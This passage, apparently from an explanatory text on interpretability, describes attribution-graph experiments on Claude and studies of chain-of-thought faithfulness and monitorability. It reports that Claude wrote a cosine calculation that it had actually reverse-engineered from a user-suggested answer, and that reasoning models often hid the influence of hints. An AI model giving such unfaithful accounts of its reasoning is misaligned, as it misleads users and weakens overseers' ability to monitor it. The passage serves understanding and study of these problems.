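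The researchers next build an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect one another and the output. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight connecting that feature to the one it points to. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short text, so a program removes the less important ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other points by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

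In the graph for Dallas, the features for "Dallas" activate those for "Texas", and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, and Claude might work differently, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, Claude answered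 "Sacramento".

These interventions are good evidence that the Texas features helped cause the answer, because changing those features changed the answer in the expected way. The last intervention also gives a contrastive explanation of why Claude answered "Austin" instead of "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the texts they tried. That is their own judgement and hard to check, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in those, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. What the method leaves out follows from how it works:

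- Attention: the graphs show what information moved from one position to another, but not why. When Claude chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced "B" back to features on the correct option without showing how the model identified it as correct.
- Error nodes: these have no explanation of their own. In a request for malicious software written with scrambled spelling, nearly everything on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.
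- Inactive features: a feature can matter by being off. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. A graph of active features does not show this unless someone already suspects it.

The arrows also match the original model only roughly. Across many pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence of the first feature on the second had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second when the first was switched off. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

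### Which observer understands the answer?

The Dallas example meets Miller's definition fairly well for a trained researcher at Anthropic, who can identify a cause of the answer, change it and predict roughly what will happen. Lindsey and colleagues report that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. Even such an expert cannot yet understand the cause for most of the other texts the team tried. They describe complexity as their most consistent finding, and say an accurate description of the model's mechanisms would apparently need an overwhelmingly large graph.

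An outside auditor is worse off, because she cannot change features in a model whose weights its developer keeps private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a free version of the method for models with published weights, and describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. An auditor with the skill and time could use this version to study such a model, but not to check Anthropic's claims about Claude.

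A Claude user needs no training to understand the sentence "it answered Austin because Dallas is in Texas." The sentence is short and, as far as the tests show, true. But the user has to trust the researchers, as Ana has to trust the lender. The sentence also sounds more complete than it is, because it omits the shortcut.

The same problem would be more serious in a language model used for lending. A researcher might find that features for missed payments lowered Ana's chance of approval, and confirm this by suppressing them. But if the error nodes contributed as much as those features, the researcher could not rule out that some of the error nodes' influence came from Ana's name or neighbourhood. The researcher could still change the name on the application and run the model again, which needs no access to the weights. That test would show whether the name affected the decision, but not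 how the model used it.

### Whether written reasoning gives the cause

An easier way for users to look for the cause of a language model's answer is to ask the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. Its features worked along two paths at once. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it would convince most people, but it does not describe what the features did. According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to describe addition separately, the second by imitating explanations in its training data.

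Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as chain of thought, is more likely to be faithful, because the model reads its earlier text as it continues and that text can affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that tested this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably did not produce it. The results depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

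Lindsey and colleagues compared a faithful case with an unfaithful one. To find the square root of 0.64, Claude actually used the square root of 64. In the other case, it had to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly, by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards, by dividing 4 by 5. The correct value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead, whereas wrong suggestions did not change the result of the square root problem. A reader who saw only the written reasoning about the cosine would have thought that Claude used it to reach the final answer.

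Larger studies also use hints, because researchers can tell from a model's answers alone whether a hint affected them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 12 reasoning models with published weights, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. It covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases. The researchers planted these hints, and models may mention other influences more or less often.

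*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without relying on planted hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of the arguments is probably not what caused the model's answer. The study finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

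Many developers care less about whether a model's reasoning fully explains the cause of its decision than about whether people monitoring that reasoning would notice misbehaviour. *Lie to Me* distinguishes this property, monitorability, from faithfulness, because reasoning can seem faithful and still omit the fact a monitor most needs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

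If a lender had a language model write its reasons before each decision, the lender could check those reasons by changing details of the application and running the model again, as it could with a forest. The lender would have to repeat each test several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.
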